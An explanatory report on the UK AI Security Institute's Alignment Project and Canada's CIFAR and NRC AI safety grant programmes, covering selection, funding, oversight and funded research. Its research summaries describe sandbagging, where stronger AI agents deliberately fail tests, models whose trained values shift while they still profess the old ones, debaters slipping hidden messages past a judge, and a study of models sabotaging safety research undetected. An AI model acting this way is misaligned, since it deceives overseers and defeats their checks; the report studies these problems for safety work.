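| Actionability | Whether it would produce clear results that others could use |
| Team | Whether the applicants had the skills, record and resources to finish it |

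A proposal had to meet all five criteria, so great originality could not make up for an unrealistic budget. UK AISI told applicants it had no preference between theory and experiments. But a theorist might find "actionability" harder to show than someone building a test, because a theorem can take years to become useful.

None of the five criteria covered additionality (whether the work would happen without the grant), although the Challenge Fund had asked about it months earlier. An established group with a long list of papers would do well on the team criterion, but would also get money elsewhere more easily. Applicants could have other funding for the same project if they declared it.

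UK AISI assigned one of its researchers to each shortlisted team as a research sponsor, to help improve the proposal over about four weeks. Sponsors advised on the scope, methods, risks and budget, and checked the full application before the team submitted it.

A separate panel then assessed the applications. UK AISI kept the sponsors off this panel because someone who had spent a month improving a proposal would want it to win. Each funder could also score applications by its own criteria. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) explained that the panel would make recommendations and a selection board would take the final decisions. The public documents do not explain how the board would settle a disagreement between the panel and a funder.

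Sponsors still had a lot of influence, because UK AISI also planned to have them review the expressions of interest. It said it would consider conflicts of interest from that stage on.

### Success rates

UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports over 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The average of fewer than two per institution suggests that a few large universities did not dominate the applications, though some may have sent many. The 60 funded projects came from eight countries.

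The chance of winning was about the same as in the Systemic Safety Grants, but the two schemes rejected people at different stages:

| | Systemic Safety Grants | Alignment Project |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | Over 300 | Over 800 |
| Shortlisted | 82 | 101 |
| Funded | 20 | 60 |
| Share of applications shortlisted | 27% | 13% |
| Share of shortlist funded | 24% | 59% |
| Overall success rate | 7% | 7.5% |

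The percentages for applications are slightly too high, because both totals are minimums.

If the Alignment Project received exactly 800 applications, 699 failed at the first stage and 41 at the second, so about 94% of unsuccessful applicants never reached the independent panel. If UK AISI followed its plan, its own researchers made most of the rejection decisions. In the earlier scheme, outside reviewers made the shortlist and UK AISI chose the winners.

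It makes sense to use specialists for the first stage because alignment is a small field, and a general reviewer might not know that someone had already tried an idea. But the institute's researchers have their own views about which approaches are promising, and they may undervalue an unfamiliar one. This is a particular risk for a programme that wants to bring in people from economics, mathematics and cognitive science. Unsuccessful applicants got no individual feedback, so they could not tell whether a reviewer had misunderstood their proposal.

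The £27 million averages £450,000 for each of the 60 projects, within the advertised range of £50,000 to £1 million. At that average, the original £15 million would have paid for about 33 projects, or a third of the shortlist. The other £12 million would have paid for about 27 more, including about 12 from OpenAI's contribution. OpenAI said that it did not influence the selection and that its grant would allow more of the "already-vetted" projects to go ahead. The high success rate at the second stage is therefore probably due in large part to money that arrived after people had applied.

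### The timetable

UK AISI planned to move quickly. It set a deadline of 10 September 2025 for expressions of interest and meant to give applicants the results a week later. At 20 minutes each, reading 800 proposals once would have taken about 270 hours, or a full week's work for seven people. Shortlisted teams were due to submit full applications by 15 October. UK AISI expected to decide between 5 and 19 November and wanted teams to start work within about two weeks of signing their agreements.

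The government announced the grants on 20 February 2026, three months after the last date planned for decisions. UK AISI may have told the winners earlier, but it has not published when it completed each stage. Ministers made the announcement at the end of the AI Impact Summit in India, which may have influenced the timing. OpenAI described its grant as money for the "current round", which suggests that some funding decisions were still open, or had only recently closed, when it joined.

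The British government's financial year may partly explain the original hurry. UK AISI recommended that the projects it paid for directly last four to six months, compared with six to 24 months for the programme in general. A four-month project starting on 1 December would have ended on 31 March, the last day of the financial year.

That is a short time for research, especially if a university first has to hire someone. Applicants raised this at a webinar in August, and UK AISI told them they could include recruitment in their timelines or ask for a later start. A grant of £450,000 over six months would come to £75,000 a month, far more than a couple of theorists would need. The larger grants probably last longer or include expensive computing.

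### "Available" or "awarded"

Official sources describe the £27 million differently. In February 2026, UK AISI and the government called it the total funding "available" for alignment research and planned a second round for that summer, which suggested that some of the money might be for later projects. By August, UK AISI's project website, *The Alignment Project*, stated that over £27 million "were awarded to over 60 projects" in the first round.

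The whole £27 million most likely went to the first round. This fits both OpenAI's account and the later notice on the website that a similar programme was unlikely in 2026. UK AISI may have finished some awards after February, which would explain why "60" became "over 60". Alternatively, the August figure may loosely describe the fund's total size, including credits or investment that no project had yet received. A list showing the cash and credits for each project would settle the question, but neither announcement included one.

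Much of the £27 million awarded was probably still unspent when UK AISI announced the grants, because researchers are normally paid after they have done the work.

### Getting paid

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which UK AISI belongs to, published a model contract for the projects it funds, though other partners may use different terms. Under the DSIT contract, a research organisation pays its own costs first and claims them back each month. It must submit each claim by the tenth working day of the following month and show that it has done the work. DSIT then pays within 30 days of approving the claim.

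Suppose a non-profit starts in March, spends £40,000 a month and claims its March costs in mid-April. If the department takes two weeks to approve the claim and another 30 days to pay, the money arrives near the end of May, when the non-profit has already spent almost £120,000 of its own. A large university can easily cover this, but a charity with three employees may not have the cash. UK AISI said it might make one advance payment in exceptional cases.

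The programme covers all eligible costs, including salaries, equipment, software and travel. Under UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Cost Guidance*, an organisation can add 20% of its labour costs for overheads without further paperwork, so £300,000 of salaries would add £60,000 for overheads. It can also calculate its own figure, which UK AISI must then review. Researchers cannot use the money for lobbying, staff training or a reserve for unexpected costs. Under the DSIT contract, they can spend it on publishing their findings and giving evidence to Parliament.

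### Reports and control

Recipients report to DSIT every month on agreed performance measures and typically have a monthly call with their research sponsor. They must get an independent auditor to confirm how they used the grant. Government auditors can examine the spending for up to seven years after the agreement ends.

These rules give the department considerable control over the research. It can change the size or scope of a project with reasonable notice, while the researchers cannot change the funded activities on their own. If it thinks progress is unsatisfactory, it can stop paying or demand money back, although it must normally give the recipient a chance to fix the problem first. Either side can end the agreement without giving a reason, with 30 working days' notice.

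Close monitoring suits projects with predictable steps, such as building a dataset, better than exploratory work. A team might spend two months trying to prove that a training method is safe and then find a counterexample. That could be a valuable result, but the team would not have the proof it had promised and would need the department's agreement to pursue something else. A sensible sponsor would presumably support the change, so a lot depends on the individual sponsor.

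Researchers own the intellectual property they produce, but the government gets a free, permanent licence to use it, publish it, or let others use it to support other projects. UK AISI told applicants that any limits on publication would depend on the project and the funder. Projects with venture capital might face more restrictions, because investors may want to keep commercially valuable findings private.

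At the end of its project, each team sends UK AISI a final report on its findings, outcomes and deliverables, which can include papers, code, experiments and prototypes. The Alignment Project's staff then check whether the team has achieved what it agreed to do. Unlike NSF's rules, the application guidance does not require anyone to publish a summary of the results.

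## The UK Alignment Project: funded research and independence from companies

Grant-holders do not have to publish a summary, so their papers are the best evidence of what the Alignment Project has produced. At least two papers crediting the fund came out in September 2026, one on incentives for AI agents and the other on a weakness in a prominent training method. Nothing public suggests that the AI companies backing the project chose the grant recipients, but UK AISI has published too little about the project's funding and grant decisions to rule out some influence. UK AISI also promised a second round for the summer of 2026, but that round never opened.

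### An agenda arranged by academic subject

UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* divides the project's two main questions (how to block dangerous actions, and how to build systems that don't attempt them) into problems for particular disciplines, ordered roughly from theory to experiment, so an economist or a cryptographer can go straight to the relevant part. Some fields get much more detail than others, mostly because UK AISI's researchers and their collaborators had already worked on them. For further ideas, the institute referred applicants to lists by Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Redwood Research. Anthropic is one of the project's backers, and Redwood's chief executive is one of its advisers.

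The 60 projects come from eight countries and cover mathematics, learning theory, economics, cognitive science and other fields. Brooks (2026), in *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*, describes four at Canadian universities, and Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees* describes two at Stanford. With four others, they give an idea of the range:

| Leaders | What they are studying |
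|---|---|
| Dirk Bergemann (Yale) and Stephen Morris (MIT) | Incentives and rules for AI agents |
| Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli (Stanford) | Training methods with more predictable results |
| Ben Van Roy (Stanford) | How training could produce a catastrophically misaligned system |
| John Duchi (Stanford) | What data AI agents need to reflect people's honest preferences |
| Zhijing Jin (Toronto) | Provable guarantees for groups of AI agents, using game theory |
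| Yonatan Kahn (Toronto) | Simulated physics data for testing theories of how AI learns |
| Linglong Kong (Alberta) | Whether corrective training can reliably fix a misaligned model |
| Bei Jiang (Alberta) | How to estimate very rare failures |
| LawZero | An AI system designed to be safe from the start |
| Arcadia Impact | Whether documents about good behaviour make models behave well |

Jiang's project shows why statisticians might be useful. If a model does something dangerous in one conversation out of a million, a tester who runs 10,000 conversations has a 99% chance of seeing nothing wrong. Jiang plans to use statistical tools designed for rare events, which language model testers seldom use.

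The four Canadian university projects each get C$165,000 (roughly £90,000) for one year and may get funding for a second. That is far below the programme's average of £450,000. CIFAR, which pays for them, has committed C$1 million, enough to fund all four projects for the first year and two of them for a second.

### When an AI agent hides its abilities

Mechanism design is the branch of economics that designs rules for people who have their own interests and private information. An auctioneer doesn't know what a painting is worth to each bidder, but can choose rules that give bidders a reason to reveal it. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) applies this approach to AI agents whose users don't know what the agents want or what they can do. The approach requires an AI's choices to be consistent enough to look as if it were pursuing something, but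 doesn't require the AI to have feelings.

One of their subjects is sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. Strong models can hide abilities this way, but weak models can't fake abilities they lack, so whether tests are useful depends on whether the stronger models are also better aligned.

In a simplified version with invented numbers, a company uses an AI agent to buy supplies. The right amount to spend is equally likely to be anything from £0 to £1,000, and only the agent knows it. Without a limit, the agent would always overspend by the same amount, so the company sets one. The limit that minimises the average squared error is £1,000 minus the overspend, which is £900 for an agent that overspends by £100 and £600 for one that overspends by £400.

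The company doesn't know whether its agent is a strong or a weak model, so it sets a hard test first:

| | Best limit for the strong model | Best limit for the weak model | What the strong model does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong model overspends by £100, weak by £400 | £900 | £600 | Passes, to get the higher limit |
| Strong model overspends by £400, weak by £100 | £600 | £900 | Fails on purpose, to get the higher limit |

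If the strong model is better aligned, the company does as well as if it had known everything from the start. If the strong model is worse aligned, the test is useless, and the company's best option is to give both models the same limit, which would be about £710 if the two cases were equally likely.

Bergemann and colleagues prove more general versions of both results. The findings matter because AI companies already use tests to decide how widely to deploy a model. But nobody knows which row describes real models, and the answer may differ from one danger to another.

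Some of the paper's more encouraging results depend on generous assumptions. For example, a designer can get any desired outcome from a group of agents by scoring what each reports about the others, but only if rewards are free and unlimited and the agents hold different beliefs about one another. Bergemann and colleagues present this as a benchmark rather than a practical method. The paper is a preliminary draft and contains no experiments on AI models.

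### Training that follows a formula

Silverstein and Ganguli want to make it easier to predict what kind of model training will produce. Training adjusts millions or billions of numbers, called parameters, to reduce a model's errors. The usual methods behave like a ball rolling downhill with friction, and it is hard to predict which hollow the ball will stop in.

Energy-conserving descent, which Silverstein developed with G. Bruno De Luca, removes the friction. Instead, the ball gets heavier as the error falls, which slows it down. Silverstein, Kunin and Shyam (2026), in *Symmetry Breaking in Transformers for Efficient and Interpretable Training*, give a simple version:

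E = ½ m v², where m = 1 / (F − F₀)^η

E is the total energy, which stays fixed, m is the mass and v is the speed. F is the current error, F₀ is a guess at the lowest possible error, and η is a setting. If η is 1 and the excess error F − F₀ falls to a quarter of its previous value, the mass quadruples and the speed halves. Training therefore lingers among good solutions. If it also mixes chaotically for long enough, the probability of finding the model near any particular solution follows a known formula:

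probability ∝ 1 / (F − F₀)^(ηd/2)

where d is the number of parameters. In a toy model with four parameters and an η of 1, a solution with a tenth of the excess error is 100 times as likely.

The method had worked badly on the transformers behind most language models. Silverstein and colleagues trace this to the way a transformer multiplies two lists of numbers, called a query and a key, to calculate how much one word should affect another. With a query of (2, 1) and a key of (1, 3), the result is 2 × 1 + 1 × 3 = 5. Rotating both lists by a quarter turn changes them to (−1, 2) and (−3, 1), but the result is still 5. In physics, a symmetry like this means that angular momentum stays constant. Once training starts to spin in these useless directions, it keeps spinning, and because the total energy is fixed, less is left for reducing the error.

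The remedy adds random offsets to the queries and to another part of the calculation so that a rotation does change the result. On a small language model with 124 million parameters, the repaired method became competitive with SOAP, a strong standard method, while storing about two numbers per parameter instead of three.

That paper credits other funders and appeared shortly before UK AISI announced the grants, so it is groundwork for the project rather than a result of it. The grant funds larger-scale tests of the method and, as UK AISI describes it, research into whether the method's predictability can help steer training towards aligned solutions.

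This last step looks difficult because the formula depends only on training error, so it doesn't favour an honest model over a deceptive one that makes equally few errors. The researchers would need to find some other difference between the two models that they could use in training. A more efficient training method would also help companies build more capable models, whether or not it made them safer, and Silverstein and colleagues give faster progress in AI as a reason to improve training.

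### A training method that a few examples can undo

Developers cannot show a model the right behaviour for every situation it will meet. One proposed solution is alignment midtraining, in which, before the final stages of training, the model is trained on a large number of documents about how it should behave. The Alignment Project and Coefficient Giving funded *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026), which tested how well this works.

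They invented a game in which a model chooses one of five ships for a trading voyage. Some models read documents about dispatchers who follow a charter of fair rules, and others read about dispatchers who maximise profit. The researchers then trained each model on 8,192 example decisions. In one version, every example fitted both motives. In another, they replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with ones that favoured the opposite motive. Finally, they gave the models choices in which the charter and profit pointed to different ships:

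| What the model had read about | Example decisions | Choices that matched its reading |
|---|---|---|
| The charter | All fitted both motives | 90% |
| The charter | 2% favoured profit | 13% |
| Profit | All fitted both motives | 92% |
| Profit | 2% favoured the charter | 46% |

In this test, 164 examples were enough to overturn the effect of 190 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of midtraining text. In conversation, however, the model that had switched from the charter to profit still endorsed the charter about as often as before, so asking it about its values would not have revealed the change.

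The researchers also checked whether models would follow rules that they had read about but not seen in the example decisions. For two such rules, reading about them raised compliance from 19% to 53% in the largest model and from 26% to 37% in a smaller one. The effect weakened when the documents described the rules without showing anyone following them. This is discouraging because the main hope for midtraining is that it will work in situations nobody can demonstrate.

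Baines and colleagues used a fictional game and models of up to 110 billion parameters, and they acknowledge that leading companies may do midtraining differently. They conclude that the public evidence does not show that midtraining can solve the main difficulties in aligning powerful AI. A company that relied on the method would have less reason to look for this result and even less to publish it, so the project is a good example of what outside funding can add.

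### Honest debaters with hidden aims

*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) is a related paper from CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. The Australian government, one of the Alignment Project's backers, paid for the work, though the paper does not name the fund. The paper studies a method in which two AIs argue in front of a judge who could not work out the answer alone, and shows that a debater can win with accurate arguments and still pass on information about something else.

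If the judge overlooks errors of less than one percentage point, a debater whose honest estimate is 50% can report 50.5% to hint at one answer to an unrelated question, or 49.5% to hint at the other. Each hint reveals very little, but the total information can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. Holland and colleagues propose checking whether a debater's reports lean consistently in one direction across several rounds. This adds to the judge's work and does not stop every hidden message.

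Geoffrey Irving, UK AISI's chief scientist, was one of the people who first proposed AI debate. It is a healthy sign that one of his institute's partners paid for a paper on the method's weaknesses.

### What influence the companies could have

The institute takes money from OpenAI and the project's other corporate backers, and it also tests companies' models. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested whether models would sabotage safety research while working as assistants in a simulated AI company. They warn that they might miss a model that did this only when it was confident it wouldn't be caught. Taking a company's money gives the institute a reason to be lenient when it finds a fault like this in that company's models.

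UK AISI already had another, probably stronger, reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI, because it needs access to the company's unreleased models. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) points out that no legislation created the institute, and that if a company refuses to let it test a model before release, nothing requires anyone to tell Parliament or the public. UK AISI could replace OpenAI's £5.6 million more easily than it could replace this access.

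The published figures don't show that governments supplied most of the fund. A government majority would help keep it independent of companies. OpenAI's money and the £5 million in computing credits from AWS come to £10.6 million. If the £27 million total includes all the credits, those two companies provided 39% of it, and Anthropic and Microsoft would need to have given only £2.9 million between them for companies to reach half. If the total excludes the credits, Anthropic and Microsoft would need to have given £7.9 million, which seems less likely. Charities and investors also contributed, which makes a government majority harder to reach.

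OpenAI's statement that it does not influence the selection is believable, because it joined only after UK AISI had drawn up the shortlist. But Anthropic and AWS had backed the project from the start, and UK AISI's guidance lets each funder score applications by its own criteria. This rule has harmless uses, such as letting an investor assess whether a project could make money. But a company could also use it to support research that helps its products and leave awkward projects to others. UK AISI has not said whether any company scored applications, or what happened if a company's scores differed from the independent panel's.

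The advisory board raises similar questions. One of its seven members, Zico Kolter, also sat on OpenAI's board, according to Transformer. UK AISI and the government's press release announcing OpenAI's contribution list only his post at Carnegie Mellon University. Another adviser, Yoshua Bengio, founded LawZero, which won one of the grants.

The press release says the board leads the project, while UK AISI says the board guides its direction and research focus. Neither says that advisers vote on grants. UK AISI told applicants it would consider conflicts of interest, but does not seem to have explained how it handled these two. In a small field, the best advisers and the best applicants will often be the same people, so LawZero may well have deserved its grant. UK AISI could remove much of the doubt by stating who took part in the decision to fund LawZero.

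The early papers are more reassuring. Baines and colleagues published an unflattering result about a method that matters to AI companies, and called on those companies to be more open about their training. But this is only one project, and it doesn't show which proposals failed.

### Arguments about size and priorities

OpenAI argues that companies are best placed to do research that needs their most advanced models and a lot of computing power, but have no such advantage in many other kinds of work. It wants outside researchers to explore ideas that would still matter if today's main methods stopped working. This is a good argument for funding theory. It also suits OpenAI's interests, because theoretical results about AI in general are less likely to embarrass the company than tests of its latest model.

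Two of the project's advisers, the computer scientists Andrea Lincoln and Shafi Goldwasser, particularly welcome its interest in provable guarantees. Lincoln argues that a solution has to withstand optimisation pressure. An AI trained hard towards a goal may find any gap in its safeguards, including those that ordinary testing has missed. Goldwasser makes a similar point about human attackers. But specifying what to prove is as hard here as it was for DARPA's researchers, and Kolter says that much research is still needed just to make the goals of alignment concrete.

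Others doubt that the project is large enough. Quinn, in *OpenAI and Microsoft Join UK Effort to Rein In Rogue AI*, calls £27 million a "rounding error" beside the trillions going into AI development, and asks how seriously the backers take it. OpenAI's contribution was less than 0.001% of the $850 billion valuation it was then close to securing. Before the extra money arrived, *Notes on UK AISI Alignment Project*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, said that £15 million "doesn't seem huge" and called the agenda "surprisingly theoretical / broad".

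Even after the extra £12 million, 41 shortlisted teams received no funding. This is better evidence that the fund was too small than the comparison with total AI investment, which makes almost any research grant look trivial. The comparison is also less relevant to theory, because £90,000 can pay for much of a mathematician's year but would buy very little training of a large model.

Speed is a more serious problem. When the project began, Irving said that progress on alignment was "not happening fast enough" compared with progress in AI. The first papers to credit the fund appeared about 13 months later, and one of them is a theoretical draft that may take years to affect how anyone builds or tests a model.

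### The missing second round

In February 2026 UK AISI and the government said that a second round would open that summer, and the plan was still on the project's research page in March. By August UK AISI had posted that it was "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026", though it expected to run other academic grant programmes. It gave no reason, and it does not seem to have opened another call for alignment research since.

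The most likely explanation is a lack of money. The first round probably used the whole £27 million, so a second round would have needed new contributions, and none of the partners has announced any. The institute's researchers may also have been short of time, because they had to supervise 60 projects as well as do their own work.

The gap matters most to the people the project was meant to attract. UK AISI had told unsuccessful applicants that they could revise their proposals and try again. Some winners may already need follow-on funding, if their grants lasted only the recommended four to six months. An economist or physicist who has spent half a year learning about alignment can easily return to their original field. If the next programmes are open only to universities, they will exclude non-profits such as Arcadia Impact, which produced one of the first two papers.

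## Canada's safety institute research programmes

The Canadian university grants in the Alignment Project are part of a larger programme that the Canadian government set up in November 2024, when it launched the Canadian AI Safety Institute (Canadian CAISI). The government promised C$27 million to the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), a charity, for projects that researchers propose. The National Research Council (NRC), a government agency, runs other projects that officials direct. By the end of March 2026, CIFAR had announced 24 projects worth about C$4.4 million. It has described their aims at length but reported few findings, and officials have published even less about the NRC's work.

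### One institute, two programmes

Canadian CAISI started with a budget of C$50 million over five years, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada launches Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2024). A small office in the federal innovation department oversees the research agenda and deals with other countries' institutes. After CIFAR's share, C$23 million remained for the NRC and the office, but the government does not seem to have published the split between them.

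The NRC works on what ministers and officials consider important. *Government of Canada announces Canadian AI Safety Institute* (Brooks, 2024) gives cybersecurity and national security as examples. The NRC also works on joint projects with other countries' safety institutes.

CIFAR, which has led Canada's national AI research strategy since 2017, has more freedom to choose safety projects. It chooses them with help from a Research Council of academics and representatives of CIFAR, the NRC and the country's national AI institutes (Toronto's Vector Institute, Montréal's Mila and Edmonton's Amii). Professors Catherine Régis, who works on health law, and Nicolas Papernot, a computer scientist, direct the programme.

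The council and outside experts score each proposal. CIFAR's *Catalyst Projects on Sociotechnical Considerations in AI Safety*, a call for proposals that opened in October 2025, based 35% of the score on societal impact and 25% on originality. The applicants' record and the project's feasibility counted for 15% each, and the mix of disciplines for 10%. If reviewers added up the weighted scores, a proposal that got 2 out of 10 for feasibility and full marks for everything else would still score 88%. The Alignment Project would have rejected it, because UK AISI required proposals to meet every criterion.

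CIFAR calls the programme independent. This is mostly fair as regards political direction, since the published procedure does not require a minister to approve the winners. But the government has some influence. Applicants had to explain how their work fitted Canadian CAISI's priorities, and the NRC, a government agency, has a seat on the council. CIFAR also depends heavily on federal money, which made up about 72% of its revenue in the year to March 2025, based on the figures in its *Financial Statements of The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research* (2025). There is no sign that officials have used this to change an award.

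### What CIFAR has funded

CIFAR has announced four sets of awards:

| Announced | Awards | Size of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 10 Catalyst Grants | C$100,000 for one year | C$1 million |
| November 2025 | 2 Solution Networks | C$700,000 over two years | C$1.4 million |
| February 2026 | 4 projects in the Alignment Project | C$165,000 for one year, with a possible second | C$1 million committed |
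| March 2026 | 8 projects led by social scientists and humanities scholars | Up to C$70,000 a year for up to two years | Over C$1 million |

Each of the first ten grants paid for up to two postdoctoral researchers. *CIFAR announces first AI safety Catalyst Grants under new national program* (Brooks, 2025) describes projects on a wide range of subjects. Alán Aspuru-Guzik at the University of Toronto is designing safeguards for autonomous chemistry laboratories, including a recorder like an aircraft's black box. Gauthier Gidel at the Université de Montréal is adapting attacks on image classifiers, the subject of DARPA's GARD programme, to find weaknesses in language models more efficiently.

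All ten teams included at least one Canada CIFAR AI Chair, whom CIFAR was already supporting through a separate programme that cost C$20.7 million in 2024–25. This is unsurprising, since the chairs include many of Canada's best-known AI researchers, but it makes it hard to judge how much difference the grants made. Some of these researchers would have studied much the same questions anyway, while C$100,000 and a new colleague may have turned others towards safety.

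### Detecting disinformation

One of the first grants went to CIPHER, a system for spotting foreign interference in politics. Matthew Taylor, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta, and Brian McQuinn of the University of Regina are combining AI that handles several kinds of media with human experts' judgement. They plan to give the finished tool to civil society groups around the world.

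Human review matters because foreign campaigns make up a small share of what people post. Suppose 1,000 of a million posts belong to such a campaign. A program that finds 900 of them but wrongly flags 1% of the rest will produce about 10,000 false alarms. A group that published the whole list would mostly be accusing innocent people. If experts check the flagged posts first, they have about 11,000 to read instead of a million, and the program can learn from their corrections.

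CIPHER's team was still developing the system in January 2026, according to *A Year of Impact for AI Safety in Canada* (Davidson, 2026). CIFAR has not published figures for how many campaigns the system catches or how many false alarms it raises.

### Explaining what an AI is doing

Another grant went to Yoshua Bengio, a Montréal computer scientist who advises the Alignment Project. Bengio wants to train an AI to work out the hidden reasons behind a statement or decision, and eventually to use it to monitor AI agents. Canada has since funded his non-profit, LawZero, jointly with Germany.

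The method uses generative flow networks, which learn to produce possible answers in proportion to their scores. Suppose an agent tries to delete a log file, and three explanations get scores of 6 for "it was saving space", 3 for "it misread the instruction" and 1 for "it was hiding a mistake". A generative flow network would pick them 60%, 30% and 10% of the time, whereas a system trained only to give the best answer would always pick the first. A monitor built this way would still consider concealment, and could block the deletion if a 10% chance of it seemed too high. However, the monitor needs a source of scores, and if it scores explanations badly, it will be wrong however carefully it samples them.

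### Fake evidence and Nigerian Pidgin

The two Solution Networks are larger teams meant to produce working tools within two years. *CIFAR launches new AI safety Networks to address synthetic evidence* (Brooks, 2025) describes both.

One team, led by Maura Grossman and Ebrahim Bagheri, is building a free, open-source tool to help courts recognise fake images and videos, and legal documents containing material that a chatbot made up. Forging a convincing video used to take a lot of time and money, and many people in court can't afford an expert to examine one. Grossman wants the tool to show when its result is uncertain. This is probably its most important feature, because a judge who sees only the word "genuine" might trust a weak result, and someone could go to prison because of it.

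The team thinks a tool that got even 50 to 70% of the way to ruling out fakes would help the courts a lot. In March 2026, the team was still designing the framework (Wilbur, 2026, *An AI safety solution network is designing a framework*).

The other network studies how language models treat Nigerian Pidgin, which over 140 million people speak. Models trained on standard English often mistake harmless Pidgin for abuse, so a social media site that uses such a model to remove insults may silence people who haven't insulted anyone. The researchers are creating tests of bias and safety for Pidgin, with help from volunteers in Nigeria. Canada's International Development Research Centre pays part of the cost.

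### Canada's share of the Alignment Project

In July 2025 Canada pledged C$1 million to the Alignment Project, to be paid through CIFAR, according to BetaKit's *Canada’s AI safety institute pledges $1 million to UK counterpart*. That is roughly £550,000, or 2% of the £27 million the partners eventually raised.

The four grants that CIFAR announced in February 2026 all went to researchers at the universities of Toronto and Alberta, so Canada joined an international fund mostly by paying its own researchers. This looks like a good deal for C$1 million, because the researchers also get computing resources and expert support through the project, and CIFAR could draw on a competition that had attracted over 800 applications.

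Bei Jiang's project in Alberta, on estimating very rare failures, has the most obvious practical use. As the previous section explained, 10,000 ordinary test conversations will almost certainly miss a failure that happens once in a million. Brooks does not name the statistical tools that Jiang will use instead, but a common one is importance sampling, in which testers concentrate on the situations where failures are likely and then correct for having done so:

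estimated failure rate = (1/n) × the sum of w over all tests that failed

Here n is the number of tests, and w is the frequency of that kind of conversation in real use divided by its frequency in the test.

Suppose a model fails only when users disguise a harmful request as fiction. Users do this in one conversation out of 10,000, and the model complies 1% of the time, so its overall failure rate is one in a million. A tester who runs 10,000 conversations of only this kind will see about 100 failures. Weighting each failure by 1/10,000 and dividing the total by the 10,000 conversations tested gives the correct rate of one in a million. The tester would have needed about 100 million ordinary conversations to see as many failures.

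Knowing which inputs to test is difficult. If the model also fails when users write in an unusual dialect, and the tester never tries it, the estimate will be too low. The tester also has to know how often people disguise requests as fiction in practice, and usually only the company running the model has that information.

Zhijing Jin's grant again raises the question of whether CIFAR is funding work that would have happened anyway. Her group, the Jinesis AI Lab, has received C$8 million in research grants since 2025 from many funders, including Coefficient Giving and Schmidt Sciences. CIFAR's C$165,000 is about 2% of that. Jin might well have found the money elsewhere, whereas a statistician with no record in AI safety probably couldn't have.

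### Social scientists and the humanities

CIFAR planned to fund up to six projects from its October 2025 call but chose eight. Davidson (2026), in *CIFAR awards over $1M to support sociotechnical challenges in AI safety*, lists them. Only two of the eight teams included a Canada CIFAR AI Chair, so this round reached many more people outside CIFAR's existing network. This is largely because the lead applicant had to be an expert in the social sciences or humanities.

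Several teams are studying persuasion. Semra Sevi and Can Mekik at the University of Toronto will survey voters repeatedly to see whether they become easier to persuade as they get used to a chatbot. Most earlier studies covered a single conversation. Michael Inzlicht, also at Toronto, is testing whether a chatbot's show of empathy makes people trust bad medical advice.

Clemens Possnig and colleagues are using economics to study whose values a model should follow. Developers often ask people which of two answers they prefer, but this doesn't show how much they care. One possible remedy is quadratic voting, in which everyone gets the same number of credits and casting n votes on an issue uses n² credits. With 100 credits, a person could cast ten votes on one issue or five votes on each of four. Someone who cares intensely about how a model discusses suicide could use all their credits on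 that issue, but would have no say on anything else. Because each extra vote on an issue takes more credits than the last, it is harder for a small group to dominate. People who secretly coordinate can still get around this, and the team is studying such manipulation.

### Why CIFAR has spent so little

CIFAR reported awarding C$2.4 million in 2025, 9% of its C$27 million. An even split of the full sum over five years would be C$5.4 million a year.

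The C$2.4 million is the sum of the ten Catalyst Grants and two Solution Networks. It represents commitments rather than spending, since the networks' money has to last until late 2027, and it excludes the programme's running costs and anything CIFAR gives the national AI institutes. In a review of the year, Davidson praises a Vector Institute study of the reliability of 11 leading models and a studio at Mila that works on the dangers of companion chatbots. Neither is among the 12 projects that CIFAR had announced, so some of the C$27 million may be reaching the institutes in other ways.

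The accounts help to explain the rest of the gap. The government is paying CIFAR the C$27 million in stages under a five-year agreement. By 31 March 2025 CIFAR had received, or was due, C$3 million. It had spent C$1.6 million of this, including C$1.1 million on "priority driven research", although it did not announce its first grants until June. The C$1.1 million may be mostly for the ten Catalyst Grants, which cost about the same and for which researchers had applied by the end of February, or it may be for the institutes. The accounts aren't detailed enough to show which.

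By the end of March 2026, more than a quarter of the programme's five years had passed, and CIFAR had announced awards worth about a sixth of the money. A slow start is normal for a new programme, and CIFAR had to appoint directors and a council, which it did by February 2025, before it could judge proposals. To award all the remaining money by November 2029, it would need to average over C$6 million a year, nearly twice its pace so far. The average it actually needs is lower, because some of the money pays for staff and events.

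Nobody has publicly explained the pace. The Alignment Project turned away 41 shortlisted teams that its partners had no grants for, and if any were Canadian, CIFAR could presumably have afforded to fund more of them.

### The National Research Council's projects

The best public account of the NRC's part in this research is Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Question Period Note* (2025), a briefing to help the minister answer questions in Parliament. By late 2025, Canadian CAISI had started 13 projects through the NRC, covering deepfake detection, safe robots, the risks of autonomous AI agents, and tests for AI models. Officials do not give the projects' names, budgets or findings, so outsiders can't judge how much work the 13 projects represent.

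The institute worked with Australia on a research agenda for the risks of AI-generated content, which the international network of safety institutes published in July 2025. It also contributed tests in Cantonese, Farsi and Telugu to joint evaluations led by Singapore and Britain. Such tests are useful because a model that refuses a dangerous request in English may comply with it in a language that its developers tested less. This was a sensible contribution for Canada, which has large communities that speak each of these languages.

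Canadian CAISI published its first blog post on 8 July 2026, almost 20 months after its launch. The post advises people who test AI models on what to share about their methods. The advice would be more persuasive if the institute had shared more about its own 13 projects.

Some of the secrecy is probably justified, because government cybersecurity research can reveal weaknesses that an attacker could use. That reason seems less likely to apply to all the work on robots or benchmarks. Taxpayers can read a paragraph about every project CIFAR has funded, but they can't find out the names of most NRC projects.

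### Present risks and extreme ones

Régis and Papernot decided to begin with known and emerging risks, such as deepfakes, privacy and discrimination, rather than the possibility that a far more intelligent AI could threaten humanity's survival. They also ruled out research on AI's environmental effects, to save money and keep the programme focused on safety. Lowey (2025), in *Canadian AI Safety Institute aims to build community of researchers*, reports both decisions from a February 2025 webinar.

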